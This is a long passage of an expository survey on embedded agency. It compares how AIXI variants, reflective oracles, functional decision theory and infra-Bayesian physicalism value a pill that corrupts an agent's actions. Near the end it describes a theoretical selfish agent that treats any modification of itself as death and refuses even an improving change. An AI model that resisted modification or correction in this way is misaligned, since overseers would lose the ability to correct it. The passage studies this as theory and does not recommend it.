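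An environment can alter the agent's memory and still pass the test. In a construction by Orseau and Ring, the environment runs without tampering for a number of steps, say ten. It then erases the last five from the agent's memory, changes the last remaining observation, and starts again. The agent really chose every action left in the history, so nothing looks wrong, even though the number of alterations grows for as long as the agent runs.

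A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. They argue that some environment could still fool a reward-seeking agent such as AIXI infinitely often. In some environments such an agent eventually becomes predictable, and a forger who can predict its actions can write a matching history. They think an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward would be safer, because no environment could predict it well enough to fool it more than a finite number of times. They argue for these claims but don't fully prove them. They also assume that the agent's code stays the same. If the code can change, recomputing proves little, because the agent may have followed different rules earlier.

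A pill could itself forge the agent's history. If it left the agent with a false memory of five wins, the history would read "pill, 1, right, 1, right, 1" and so on, and the recomputing agent would value the next pill at 6.

### Drugs that would make the agent better

Damage is easy to write as an *f*, because a rule for pressing the wrong button, or for pressing at random, is far simpler than AIXI's own reasoning. Improvement is harder to write. Suppose the agent has to solve a puzzle to find out which button is correct, and the puzzle is too hard for it unless it takes a pill that makes it cleverer. Any *f* that produces the drugged agent's presses has to solve the puzzle, so the agent couldn't work out beforehand what its cleverer self would do. It could still learn from experience that it wins more often after the pill, and rough trends of that kind might be enough for many decisions.

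The difficulty would arise for approximations of AIXI, but not for AIXI itself, which has unlimited computing power and nothing to gain from an upgrade. One hope is that an approximation with more computing power would look back at its earlier mistakes, treat them as corrupted actions, and conclude that extra computing power reduces corruption. Nobody has proved that this would happen, and the approximations might not improve steadily enough for it to work.

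A different limit applies even to exact AIXI. Suppose the agent has ten buttons, and a drug makes it press its second choice. The function *f* receives only the first choice, so it would have to work out how AIXI ranks the other nine, which no program can do in general. Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI is harder to compute than the environments in its hypothesis class. The specialist replies that no computable agent could learn an uncomputable transformation either. That is true, but a program could work out a computable agent's ranking.

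### What matching AIXI is worth

Under the theorem, a drugged agent does exactly as well as AIXI would in the corresponding world, but AIXI does not always do well. The guarantee in *From AGI to ASI* gives more weight to simpler environments, and an environment's simplicity depends on which universal computer runs the programs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice of computer can make AIXI behave very badly.

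One of their examples involves only swaps between an agent's two actions over a lifetime of *m* steps. Every program on their computer must begin with *m* extra bits, one for each step. A 1 swaps the two actions at that step, and a 0 leaves them alone. All strings of *m* bits have the same weight, so at each step the agent assigns a probability of one half to a swap, whatever has happened before. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward. In the pill game, this AIXI would be indifferent between the two buttons, and between taking the pill and leaving it, no matter what it observed during its lifetime.

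In their other example, they choose a policy and give AIXI a dogma by having it put a lot of weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives 0 reward forever after the first departure. AIXI then keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than a small ε. Suppose the policy is "take the override pill in every game, then aim for the right button". This yields an average reward of 0.25 per step over the six steps of a game, while abstaining would yield 0.83. If ε is 0.1, the agent values any departure at no more than 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, so it keeps taking the pill even though it has an accurate record of what the pill does.

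Leike and Hutter call both computers unnatural, although nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They exploit a more ordinary weakness, which is that AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it follows and may never learn what a different policy would have brought, much like the sober agent that never finds out which pill it was offered. Adding exploration helps. A variant called BayesExp explores so much that its average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero, whichever computer defines the weights. To do this, it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward, presumably including swallowing unknown pills.

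### The same boundary in language-model agents

Agents built on language models have a boundary of this kind by design. The model writes text, including requests to use tools. Ordinary software around it, called the runtime, decides which requests to carry out and returns the results as text. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) names this boundary after Descartes without making a metaphysical claim, and defends it, with qualifications, as a design choice. Developers can log what crosses the boundary, limit which tools the model may use, and run its code where it can do little harm. When the runtime blocks or changes a request, the executed action differs from the intended one, and the model can learn this from the returned text.

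The design also has drawbacks. The model has information about the runtime's memory and stopping rules only if someone writes it into its input, and small changes in formatting can alter its behaviour considerably. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also predicts that the boundary between model and runtime will weaken. As developers train models on the results of using tools, decisions such as when to retry or stop move from the runtime into the model.

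This mainly defends the boundary as a way for people to build and oversee agents, and it leaves open whether an agent can foresee changes to itself. An edit to the model's weights, which is the closest thing such an agent has to the pill, happens on the model's side of the boundary. The log would then contain different requests, but different inputs could also have caused them. Developers who had kept a copy of the old model could run it on the same inputs and compare the results, much as the recomputing agent compares what it would have chosen with what its body did. The edited model couldn't make this comparison alone, because it would have only its new weights.

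## The view that an agent should predict its own actions

An agent that records the buttons its body pressed can learn from them if its model has to predict them. AIXI's programs take actions as input and don't predict them. Supporters of self-prediction propose using one model to predict the whole record, both actions and percepts. "After the pill, I press the wrong button in 90% of rounds" is then an ordinary hypothesis, which gains or loses weight as the agent records more presses.

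Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about itself. Under the steady hypothesis, it presses the right button in 99% of rounds, with or without the pill. Under the drug hypothesis, it does the same when sober but presses right in only 10% of rounds after the pill. The drug hypothesis takes 10 more bits to write down, so it starts with about a thousandth of the steady hypothesis's weight. The agent then takes the pill and presses wrong, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. The probability of that sequence is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066, under the drug hypothesis and about one in a hundred million under the steady hypothesis. After this single game, the drug hypothesis has about 6,500 times the weight of the steady hypothesis.

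The forecast helps only if the agent plans with it. Write ρ for the joint model and *h* for the history so far. The agent scores an action *a* by

$$Q_\rho(h,a) = \sum_{e} \rho(e \mid h a)\,\bigl[\,r(e) + V_\rho(h a e)\,\bigr]$$

where *r*(*e*) is the reward in percept *e*, and $V_\rho$ is the total reward the agent can expect afterwards if ρ supplies every later action as well as every later percept. The agent takes the action with the highest score. This rule has one maximisation, over the present action, where AIXI's formula has six for the same game.

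Taking the pill now scores 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5. Abstaining scores 5 × 0.99 = 4.95, so the agent refuses the pill.

This depends on good forecasts. The agent refuses the pill only if it expects to press right at least 20 percentage points more often when sober than when drugged. An agent with no experience of itself might give each button a probability of one half in every round. It would score the pill at 3.5 and abstaining at 2.5, so it would take the pill. One drugged game would usually change its mind, because once it forecasts a 0.1 probability of pressing right when drugged, the pill scores 1.5 and abstaining still scores 2.5.

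### From evidential planning to Self-AIXI

Everitt and colleagues had most of the components of this view in 2015, since their agent's model already assigns probabilities to its own actions. They define two sequential forms of evidential decision theory. An action-evidential agent conditions on each action as its plan reaches it, while a policy-evidential agent conditions on its whole future plan from the start.

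Suppose the agent thinks the pill is equally likely to be real or a dud that doesn't affect its choices. A policy-evidential agent considers taking the pill and then pressing right five times. A drugged agent does that in only one of every 100,000 games, so, assuming it carries out the plan, the policy-evidential agent is almost certain that the pill is a dud. An action-evidential agent reaches the same conclusion by updating after each imagined press. Both agents still score the plan at 6 because they assume they will carry it out. A self-predicting agent would instead average over the actions it predicts it will take.

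Self-AIXI uses the forecast. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for a different purpose. Game-playing systems such as MuZero search ahead for good moves, then train a network to predict the moves the search chose, so later searches need less computation. Catt and colleagues wanted an ideal version of this process that they could prove theorems about.

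Their agent has two mixtures. One, ξ, averages over possible environments, as in AIXI, and the other, ζ, averages over policies that the agent might be running. Percepts shift the weights in ξ, and actions shift the weights in ζ. The agent then applies the one-step rule, with ζ supplying the later actions:

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_{a} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

The agent estimates that its chosen action is at least as good as an action drawn from ζ would be on average. Once the action enters the history, ζ assigns such choices a higher probability, so the agent makes its next estimate assuming a slightly better future self. For example, a sober Self-AIXI that initially expects to press either button equally often will press the right-hand one because it gives a reward of 1, and will soon predict that it will keep doing so.

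Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's if the agent's own policy is among the policies in ζ and its forecasts meet a condition they call "sensible off-policy". Both assumptions later caused problems. They also ran approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

AIXI takes the pill, but Self-AIXI can learn to forecast a drugged agent's presses and refuse it, if ζ includes a policy that describes those presses. This is consistent with the theorem that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI, because the theorem applies only to histories in which the one-step rule produces every action. A drugged agent's presses come from the rule and the drug together.

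### Joint AIXI and the environment that copies

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Wyeth and Hutter studied a more direct approach, which applies AIXI's preference for short programs to the interleaved record of actions and percepts. People usually assumed such an agent would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before them.

Joint AIXI predicts each percept from everything before it, including the action it has just taken, so programs that predicted that action gain weight. It then plans as AIXI does, maximising at every later step, so it still values the pill at 6, however accurately its model predicts the drugged presses. Wyeth and Hutter note that their methods would also apply to a version that uses the one-step rule.

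The main negative result about joint AIXI uses an environment that has two actions, 0 and 1, and returns the chosen action as the reward. A person would spot the pattern within a few rounds. Yet for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole record of percepts, given those actions, falls towards zero. This can't happen to ordinary AIXI, because one of its programs just copies the action. If that program has a weight of 1/1000, the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns to the record can never fall below 1/1000.

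The problem arises because joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, since some programs stop printing. Wyeth and Hutter show that rescaling them to add up to 1, called Solomonoff normalisation, lets the agent learn any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions. For example, if the original probabilities were 0.6 for the correct percept and 0.01 for the wrong one, the rescaled probability of the correct one would be about 0.98. So even on the bad sequence, joint AIXI keeps assigning probability to the record ending, but has no lasting tendency to expect the wrong percept.

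They doubt that normalisation also works in environments that involve chance, although the question is open.

The negative result covers only the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the bad sequence, which is uncomputable. A real joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside its hypothesis class, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them.

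### Why AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses

For AIXI, choosing an action is harder than predicting a percept. Its hypothesis class contains the environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. The program's estimates rise towards the true value, but there may never be a way to tell how close they are. This is a problem when an agent has to compare actions. If the estimates have reached 0.6 for the right button and 0.5 for the wrong one, either might still rise, and the agent can't be certain which will end up higher, however long it waits.

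Limit computability is a weaker requirement, which allows the estimates to go down as well as up as long as they eventually approach the true value. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reports that AIXI isn't even limit computable. A version whose value can be slightly below the best possible is limit computable, but it is still outside the class of environments that AIXI considers.

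Adding the agent to the class by hand doesn't solve the problem. Self-AIXI's choices depend on ζ, so if its designers add its present policy to ζ, its forecasts change, its choices may change as a result, and the added policy may no longer describe the agent. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same loop for two players who model each other. Each time one player adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its own policy may change, and the other player must then add that new policy to its hypotheses.

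Theorists often study uncomputable things by imagining an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle would not remove the mismatch, because an agent that weighs hypotheses about machines with that oracle may need a stronger oracle to make its choices, and so on without end. A reflective oracle avoids this because it answers questions about machines that use the same oracle.

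A machine can ask the oracle whether a given machine outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

### The contrarian machine

The oracle needs to give random answers to machines that act against predictions about themselves. Suppose a machine asks the oracle, "Is the probability that I do A greater than one half?", and does A exactly when the answer is no.

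Let *q* be the true probability that the machine does A. If *q* were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the machine would never do A, so *q* would be 0. If *q* were below one half, the oracle would answer no and the machine would always do A, so *q* would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *q* must be ½, where the oracle may randomise. The machine does A exactly when the answer is no, so the oracle must answer no half the time and yes the other half.

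The threshold determines the result. If a machine does A unless the oracle answers yes when asked whether the probability of A is above 0.9, the machine does A with probability 0.9 and the oracle answers yes with probability 0.1.

The solution also depends on the machine never reading the exact probability. If a display showed it "exactly one half", the machine would never do A, because one half isn't below one half, and the display would be wrong. With a reflective oracle, a machine can query one threshold after another and estimate a probability to any precision, but it can't test for an exact tie. The oracle therefore gives consistent forecasts to agents that consult it this way, which is a weaker guarantee than giving every conceivable agent a forecast it can read and defy.

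Meulemans and colleagues credit Fallenstein and colleagues with proving in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, and Leike and colleagues with finding limit-computable ones in 2016. An AIXI-like agent whose hypotheses are machines with a reflective oracle can itself be such a machine, so it is one of its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter say this reflective AIXI is easier to approximate than the original. A program that makes some random choices can approximate it, stopping at any time with an answer that is better the longer the program has run.

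The larger class should also cover the drug that makes the agent press its second choice of ten buttons, an effect that AIXI's programs couldn't represent. A machine with the oracle can estimate how such an agent values each button, so it can identify the second choice unless there is a tie.

### Self-reflective AIXI

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) combines these pieces in self-reflective AIXI. This agent has one joint model of its actions and percepts, built from machines with access to a reflective oracle, and it uses the one-step rule.

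One of Wyeth's examples is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. An AIXI agent that treated the actions it executed as its own choices would keep going back into those rooms because it would plan to behave properly the next time. Wyeth writes, "For AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction". Self-reflective AIXI can learn that it misbehaves in those rooms and take this into account when deciding whether to enter.

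If the world, the agent's policy and the action corruption are all machines with the oracle, the joint model learns to predict the histories that actually occur. If every action also keeps some fixed minimum chance of happening, the agent's scores approach the true values with the corruption included, so in the long run its intended action is nearly the best one available. Without that minimum, the agent might never find out what follows from actions it doesn't take. Wyeth calls cases that meet these conditions contrived.

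Self-reflective AIXI makes poor use of the swap pill, which the recomputing agent could exploit by aiming for the wrong button. Its record contains only the executed presses, and these show that pressing the right button gives a reward of 1. After taking the pill, it would therefore aim for the right button and get 0 nine times in ten. It correctly forecasts a reward of 1.5 with the pill, so it refuses the pill and gets 5. Wyeth accepts this drawback because, in Wyeth's view, a decision theory should tell an agent which action to take if it has control.

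Wyeth's strongest case for the agent excludes such swaps. It allows situations in which the agent's choice makes no difference, and noisy ones in which the body occasionally carries out a different action from the one chosen. With two buttons, the chance of a switch must stay below one half, so that aiming for the correct button is still best.

This also helps when the agent took a pill an hour ago. The agent can work out that pressing right scores higher, whatever its model forecasts for the current round. If the drug determines the press, the comparison does no harm. If the agent's choice determines it, further presses will correct the forecast.

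### When an agent trusts itself too little

An agent that relies on forecasts of its later actions can also be too pessimistic about itself. Wyeth describes an agent that wants to get from one island to another and is an excellent swimmer, but could choose to sink once in the water. Suppose staying put is worth 5, reaching the other island 10 and drowning 0. If the agent gives itself a 40% chance of swimming, jumping in has an expected value of 4, so it stays put. Because it never jumps, it never discovers that it would have swum. An agent that planned every later action would jump in and get 10.

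An agent that plans this way loses 3.5 in the pill game because it trusts itself too much, and one that relies on its forecast loses 5 on the island because it trusts itself too little. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

The condition that Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy" rules out cases like the island. It requires that, on average, the gap between the best reward the agent could get and the reward it forecasts for itself is not much larger after an untried action than after the actions it expects to take. If each later reward counts for 90% of the one before it, "much larger" means more than about 11% larger. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in some exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it tacitly assumes the agent knows it would swim if it jumped.

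Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture by constructing an environment and a universal computer for which Self-AIXI never learns to act as well as its own beliefs allow. Its hypothesis class includes the true world, with the agent in it, from the start, so the failure doesn't come from a missing hypothesis. They chose the computer to produce a failure, as Leike and Hutter did in their examples of bad priors, so the result doesn't show how common the failure is.

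Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a clearer one. Under the proposed theorem, an agent that is nearly certain it will keep using the one-step rule will act almost as well as possible in a deterministic environment. Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't expect to take. Wyeth also doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

### Planning further ahead

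Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents between these extremes. A *k*-step planner maximises over its next *k* actions and uses its forecast for the later ones. In the pill game, the decision about the pill is the first of six actions. If the agent forecasts a probability of 0.1 for each drugged right press, the value it assigns to the pill depends on *k* as follows.

| Actions chosen by planning | Actions left to the forecast | Value of taking the pill |
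|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |

If the agent predicts that it will always press right when sober, refusing the pill is worth 5 however far ahead it plans. The agent refuses the pill if it plans four or fewer actions ahead, and takes it if it plans five or more. Each extra planned press replaces an accurate estimate of 0.1 with a 1 that the drugged agent is unlikely to achieve.

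Meulemans and colleagues show that if the agent plans further and further ahead, and its class contains the true world, it ends up acting almost as well as its own beliefs allow. Their counterexample shows that this can fail for a fixed *k*. But these results assume that the planner chooses every action. A drug breaks that assumption, and the table shows how much the agent loses by planning as if it still held.

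Their ideal agent plans without limit and ignores its forecast of its own actions when it chooses. It would therefore take the pill, however accurate the forecast.

### Learning about the drug from others

One of Bensinger's complaints was that AIXI can watch a drug affect people and mice without drawing conclusions about itself. An agent with a joint model can draw such conclusions. Each hypothesis in Meulemans and colleagues' model, which they call a universe, is a single description of how the agent and everything around it behave. The agent updates the weights of these universes using both its actions and its percepts, so evidence about another agent can also be evidence about itself.

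Suppose an agent watches a robot of its own design take the pill and press the wrong button nine times in ten. The universe might have a single rule for how the drug affects every robot of this design, or a separate rule for each robot. If each rule takes 20 bits to write, a universe with one shared rule has about a million times the prior weight of a universe with two separate rules. The agent can therefore lower its estimate of how often it would press the right button on the drug, even before it has taken the pill itself.

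Meulemans and colleagues prove a general version of this. An agent that gives simpler universes more weight has beliefs that link its own policy to its environment, whichever universal computer defines the weights. For any chosen strength, some pairs of policy and environment have a link at least that strong. The theorem doesn't guarantee a strong link in any particular case, such as two robots and a pill.

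Wyeth thinks the difference between joint and separate beliefs matters less than this suggests. With reflective oracles, the two kinds of model assign every history the same probability up to a constant factor. An agent with separate beliefs could include the policy "after the pill, press as the other robot did" among its hypotheses about itself. Wyeth therefore describes the choice as an inductive bias, which affects how much weight each hypothesis starts with and which experience can correct. An agent that will take the pill many times can get that experience. But an agent offered the pill once, or holding an anvil over its own head, has to rely on its starting weights, so it matters a good deal whether the other robot's experience counts as evidence.

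### What the oracles don't settle

Reflective oracles make self-prediction consistent, but they don't always determine what an agent will do. For example, a conformist machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of doing A is greater than one half, and does A if the answer is yes. The oracle is correct if it always answers yes, because the machine then always does A, but it is also correct if it always answers no, because the machine then never does A. Answering yes or no by a fair coin flip is consistent too. Nothing about the machine favours any of these three answers.

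An agent whose behaviour depends on how far it trusts itself might face the same problem. Wyeth suggests that agents playing against copies of themselves would probably need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but hasn't worked this out. The oracle also has to assign the missing probability of machines that never produce an output to 0 or 1, and this choice is arbitrary and unrelated to how simple the machines are.

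Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions only about the joint model's own predictions, such as whether the next bit of a history is 1 with a probability greater than *p*. As a result, machines that never answer contribute nothing to the predictions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for every suitable set of starting weights, but they don't know whether it is unique. All agents that use the inductor must share the same starting weights. Each agent can ask only a limited number of questions per output, so the agent can only approximate planning to a finite depth.

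These agents all have unlimited computing power, so none of them could run on a real machine. The theory therefore explains little about drugs that work by slowing an agent's thinking, since slower thinking wouldn't hurt an agent that can finish any calculation. Wyeth and Hutter consider this the one serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own self-improvement. Wyeth adds that any agent inside a computationally limited universe is itself limited, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents might describe nothing.

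Wyeth answers that some problems of embeddedness have little to do with computing power. The pill problem seems to be one of them, since an agent needs only a few sums to calculate a value of 1.5 from a forecast of 0.1.

Some practical systems also predict both actions and percepts. Meulemans and colleagues compare their joint model to a language model, which learns to predict the next token whether it comes from the agent or from the world. Such a model forecasts its own behaviour without infinite regress because it simply computes an output. But developers usually train it on large batches of separate episodes, not one unbroken life, and it is an open question whether this comes close enough to ideal prediction.

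The guarantees also depend on realizability. A reflective oracle allows the agent's hypothesis class to include the agent itself, but the class must also include the rest of the world. Even then, the agent, like AIXI, may never learn what would have happened under a different policy.

Joint beliefs can make this worse. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent expected any change of policy to lead to low rewards. An agent with a joint model might instead treat the change as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. If it thinks that agents who refuse pills mostly live in universes where every reward is 0, it expects nothing from refusing. It therefore takes the pill in every game, gets an average reward of 1.5 and never learns what reward refusing would have brought. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any deterministic policy, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best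 response.

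## The view that the agent is a program which the physical world runs

Self-reflective AIXI learns how a pill affects it from a record of its own actions and percepts. For such a record to exist, an agent must already be defined, with a place where actions go out and percepts come in. Some theorists instead start from the physical world, treat the agent as a program, and ask where in the world, if anywhere, that program is running. On this view, a pill is a physical event that may change what program the world runs.

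### Bits on the environment's tape

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring move the agent into its environment in stages. They begin with an agent that has limited memory and computing time and can rewrite itself. At each step, its policy returns an action and the policy the agent will use next. Nothing else can change the code, so this agent is still dualistic.

In the next version of the model, the agent's code and memory are inside the environment. The agent only proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy the agent will actually have. An agent that swallowed the pill might propose to stay unchanged but get back code altered by the drug. An outside machine with unlimited computing power still runs whatever code the agent has.

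In the last stage, the environment also runs the agent's code. Orseau and Ring model the environment as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, with one tape for the agent. The environment uses this tape like any other. The agent has no processor of its own and no special channel for actions and percepts, and the environment's physics determines how fast the agent thinks.

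Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's tape at step *t*. Programmers write the initial program $\pi_1$, which may have at most ℓ bits. The best initial program is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\ell}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here ρ gives the probability that the physics turns the earlier contents into $\pi_t$, *u* scores the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step *t*. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one maximises only once, over what someone could write on the tape at the start, and then averages over what the physics does.

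Orseau and Ring don't discuss drugs, but the pill is easy to add. Suppose the score is the reward in the game and every step counts equally. A program that takes the pill gets 1, but the drug then changes its bits through ρ, so it averages 0.1 per round afterwards and scores 1.5 in total. A program that refuses scores 5. A program might do better by keeping a copy of its code where the drug can't reach it and restoring the copy straight after swallowing the pill. It would then score 6, and this time the 6 would be correct.

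The paper's example is a block of cells in the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell switches on or off depending on its neighbours. Programmers choose the block's initial pattern, and the block scores 1 for every step in which a small part of it, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so a high-scoring block has to avoid them. Nothing inside the block has to represent the score, and the edge between the block and the rest of the grid may soon blur or disappear. A drug like the pill would correspond to a glider that missed the heart but hit the cells that control the block's actions.

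When an embedded agent calculates the consequences of its actions, the calculation also changes the world, so it has to refer to itself. Orseau and Ring write that their framework "circumvents this issue entirely". The framework computes each program's value from outside and selects the best program, which may or may not reason about itself. They accept that only the processes that set up the initial program, such as its programmers, make genuine choices, and that the programmers are also part of the environment.

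This resolves the puzzle about the agent that took the pill an hour ago. The programmers consult the 0.9 probability of a wrong press, but the tape does the pressing, so nobody who reads the number can make it false. However, the drugged agent gets no advice from this, and a sober agent doesn't learn how to think about the pill. A program that foresees the drug's effects and refuses it scores 5, the same as a program with a fixed instruction never to swallow anything.

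Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Nearly everything depends on ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that they lack insight into it. One of their few general results is that when the environment contains the agent's code, no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run. This is because, for any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

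The complaint is fair if the aim is to explain how an agent could reason well. The formula still gives the correct value for the pill, as it would for any other drug whose physics ρ described.

### The output of a decision procedure

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) still has the agent do the reasoning but changes what it reasons about. Under causal decision theory, an agent asks what would happen if its body took a certain action. Under functional decision theory, the agent treats its decision procedure as a mathematical function and asks what would happen if that function returned a certain output.

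Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Someone who sees one display can be fairly sure what the other shows, but not certain, because a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit.

The theories differ most clearly when someone else computes the same function as the agent. Suppose an agent and her psychological twin, in separate rooms, must each cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects, because her act can't affect her twin's and she gains $1,000 by defecting whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. If the agent instead asks what their shared procedure should return, she cooperates, her twin does too, and each gets $1,000,000.

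If *P* holds the agent's probabilities, *G* is a graph of what depends on what, *x* is what the agent has observed and *V* is the value of the outcome, the rule is

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) := \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl(V \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x}) = a)\bigr)$$

In the agent's model, the expression with underlined letters names a variable that stands for the output of the calculation the agent is carrying out. The agent can refer to this variable without knowing its value, so the self-reference causes no problem.

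Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss a drug like the pill, but their rule applies to it directly. The rule intervenes on the procedure's output rather than on the press, so the arrow from the drug to the press stays in place. The agent therefore values the override pill at 1.5 and the swap pill at 5.5. A dualistic agent can reach the same values if it treats its intentions as its actions. Functional decision theory adds a way to describe a drug that puts a different procedure in control.

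The nearest case in their paper concerns an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and usually gives them lung cancer, although smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the lesion as a switch between two decision functions. With the lesion, the body carries out the output *s* of a function that values smoking at $1,000. Without it, the body carries out the output *r* of a function that slightly dislikes smoking:

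$$\mathrm{Act}(\text{lesion}, s, r) = s, \qquad \mathrm{Act}(\text{no lesion}, s, r) = r$$

A person with the lesion can't tell which function she is running. If she gives the lesion probability *p*, she finds that returning "smoke" is better than returning "refrain" by *p* × $1,000. The $1,000 is multiplied by *p* because her output makes a difference only if her function controls her body.

This suggests an answer for the agent that took the pill an hour ago. Suppose its sober procedure controls the press in only 10% of rounds, and the drugged brain causes a wrong press in the rest. Returning "right" is then better than returning "wrong" by 0.1 × 1, so the agent should return "right". It can still believe that its hand will probably press the wrong button, because the comparison is only between what the procedure could return.

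Philosophers have objected that the lesion case is contrived because the person doesn't know her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree and recommend dropping it. Drugs are a more natural example, since people often don't know whether something they drank is affecting their judgement.

The theory has two serious gaps. First, to compare outputs, the agent must imagine its function returning something that it does not return, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of how to do this, though they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. Second, they have no method for working out the graph *G* from observation, which they call perhaps the largest open problem in the study of the theory. So the agent can value the pill correctly only if someone has already told it to what extent a drugged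 brain still runs its procedure.

### Beliefs about physics and programs together

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to derive this information from the agent's own beliefs. Each of their hypotheses covers the state of the physical world and what every program returns. For example, someone watching a computer work through a long sum doesn't know the answer or which digits will appear on the screen, but she knows the two will match.

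The "infra-Bayesian" part of the name refers to how the agent handles uncertainty. The agent can hold a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and it judges each plan by the worst distribution in the set. It can therefore be entirely uncertain what a program returns, including its own program, without assigning a specific probability such as one half.

In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asked how such an agent finds itself in the world. Kosoy starts with the agent's source code, a program that takes a history of actions and percepts and returns an action. Suppose the history ends with the sight of a red room, and the program can return "lift the left hand" or "lift the right hand". If a hypothesis describes a different physical world for each output, then on that hypothesis the world is running the agent in a red room. If it describes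 the same world for both, the world need not be running the agent in that room.

The two outputs may also lead to worlds that differ only in part. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the probabilities of the physical outcomes φ under the two outputs. Their overlap is

$$\sum_{\varphi} \min\bigl\{P_1(\varphi),\, P_2(\varphi)\bigr\}$$

Kosoy and Appel prove that if the agent is entirely uncertain which output the program returns, the highest possible probability that the world isn't running the program equals this overlap.

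They don't apply the test to drugs. In the pill case, the program can be the agent's sober decision procedure, and its input can be the history after the agent swallows the pill. If we consider only which button the agent presses, the test gives these results.

| State of the agent | Chance of a right press if the program returns "right" | Chance of a right press if it returns "wrong" | Overlap |
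|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Override pill | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Swap pill | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A drug that makes it press at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The world is certain to run the sober agent's program. After the agent takes the override pill, the probability that the world fails to run the program can be as high as 0.9. A swap pill that worked in every round would have an overlap of 0, the same as for a sober agent, because each press would still depend entirely on what the program returned.

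A more detailed description of the world can lower the overlap but can't raise it. If the override pill affects only the hand, the agent's choice still leaves a trace in its brain, so the overlap falls to 0 in a description that includes the neurons. If the pill instead replaces the deliberation in 90% of rounds, the sober program's output may leave no trace in those rounds, in which case the overlap stays at 0.9. Defenders of AIXI can treat a faulty hand and a faulty decision alike because both produce the same percepts. On the view described in this section, they are different physical events, and the agent can tell them apart.

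The value of the pill depends on the agent's preferences, which in this theory are about which programs run and what they return. A selfish agent cares about the histories its own program goes through. If the program stops running, Kosoy and Appel fill in the rest of the history with the worst possible continuation, so death is always the worst outcome. Kosoy told Filan that one can view modifying an agent as a special case of destroying it.

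Suppose the pill replaces the agent's program for all five rounds with one that presses right a tenth of the time. A selfish agent would count 1 for the pill and 0 for every round after it. Its total of 1 is below the true average of 1.5, but the agent still correctly refuses the pill. It would also assign a value of 1 to a pill that replaced its program with a better one that always pressed right, and so refuse it, even though the true total would be 6. Kosoy and Appel allow preferences about other programs too, and an agent that cared about a program keeping the score might take the second pill.

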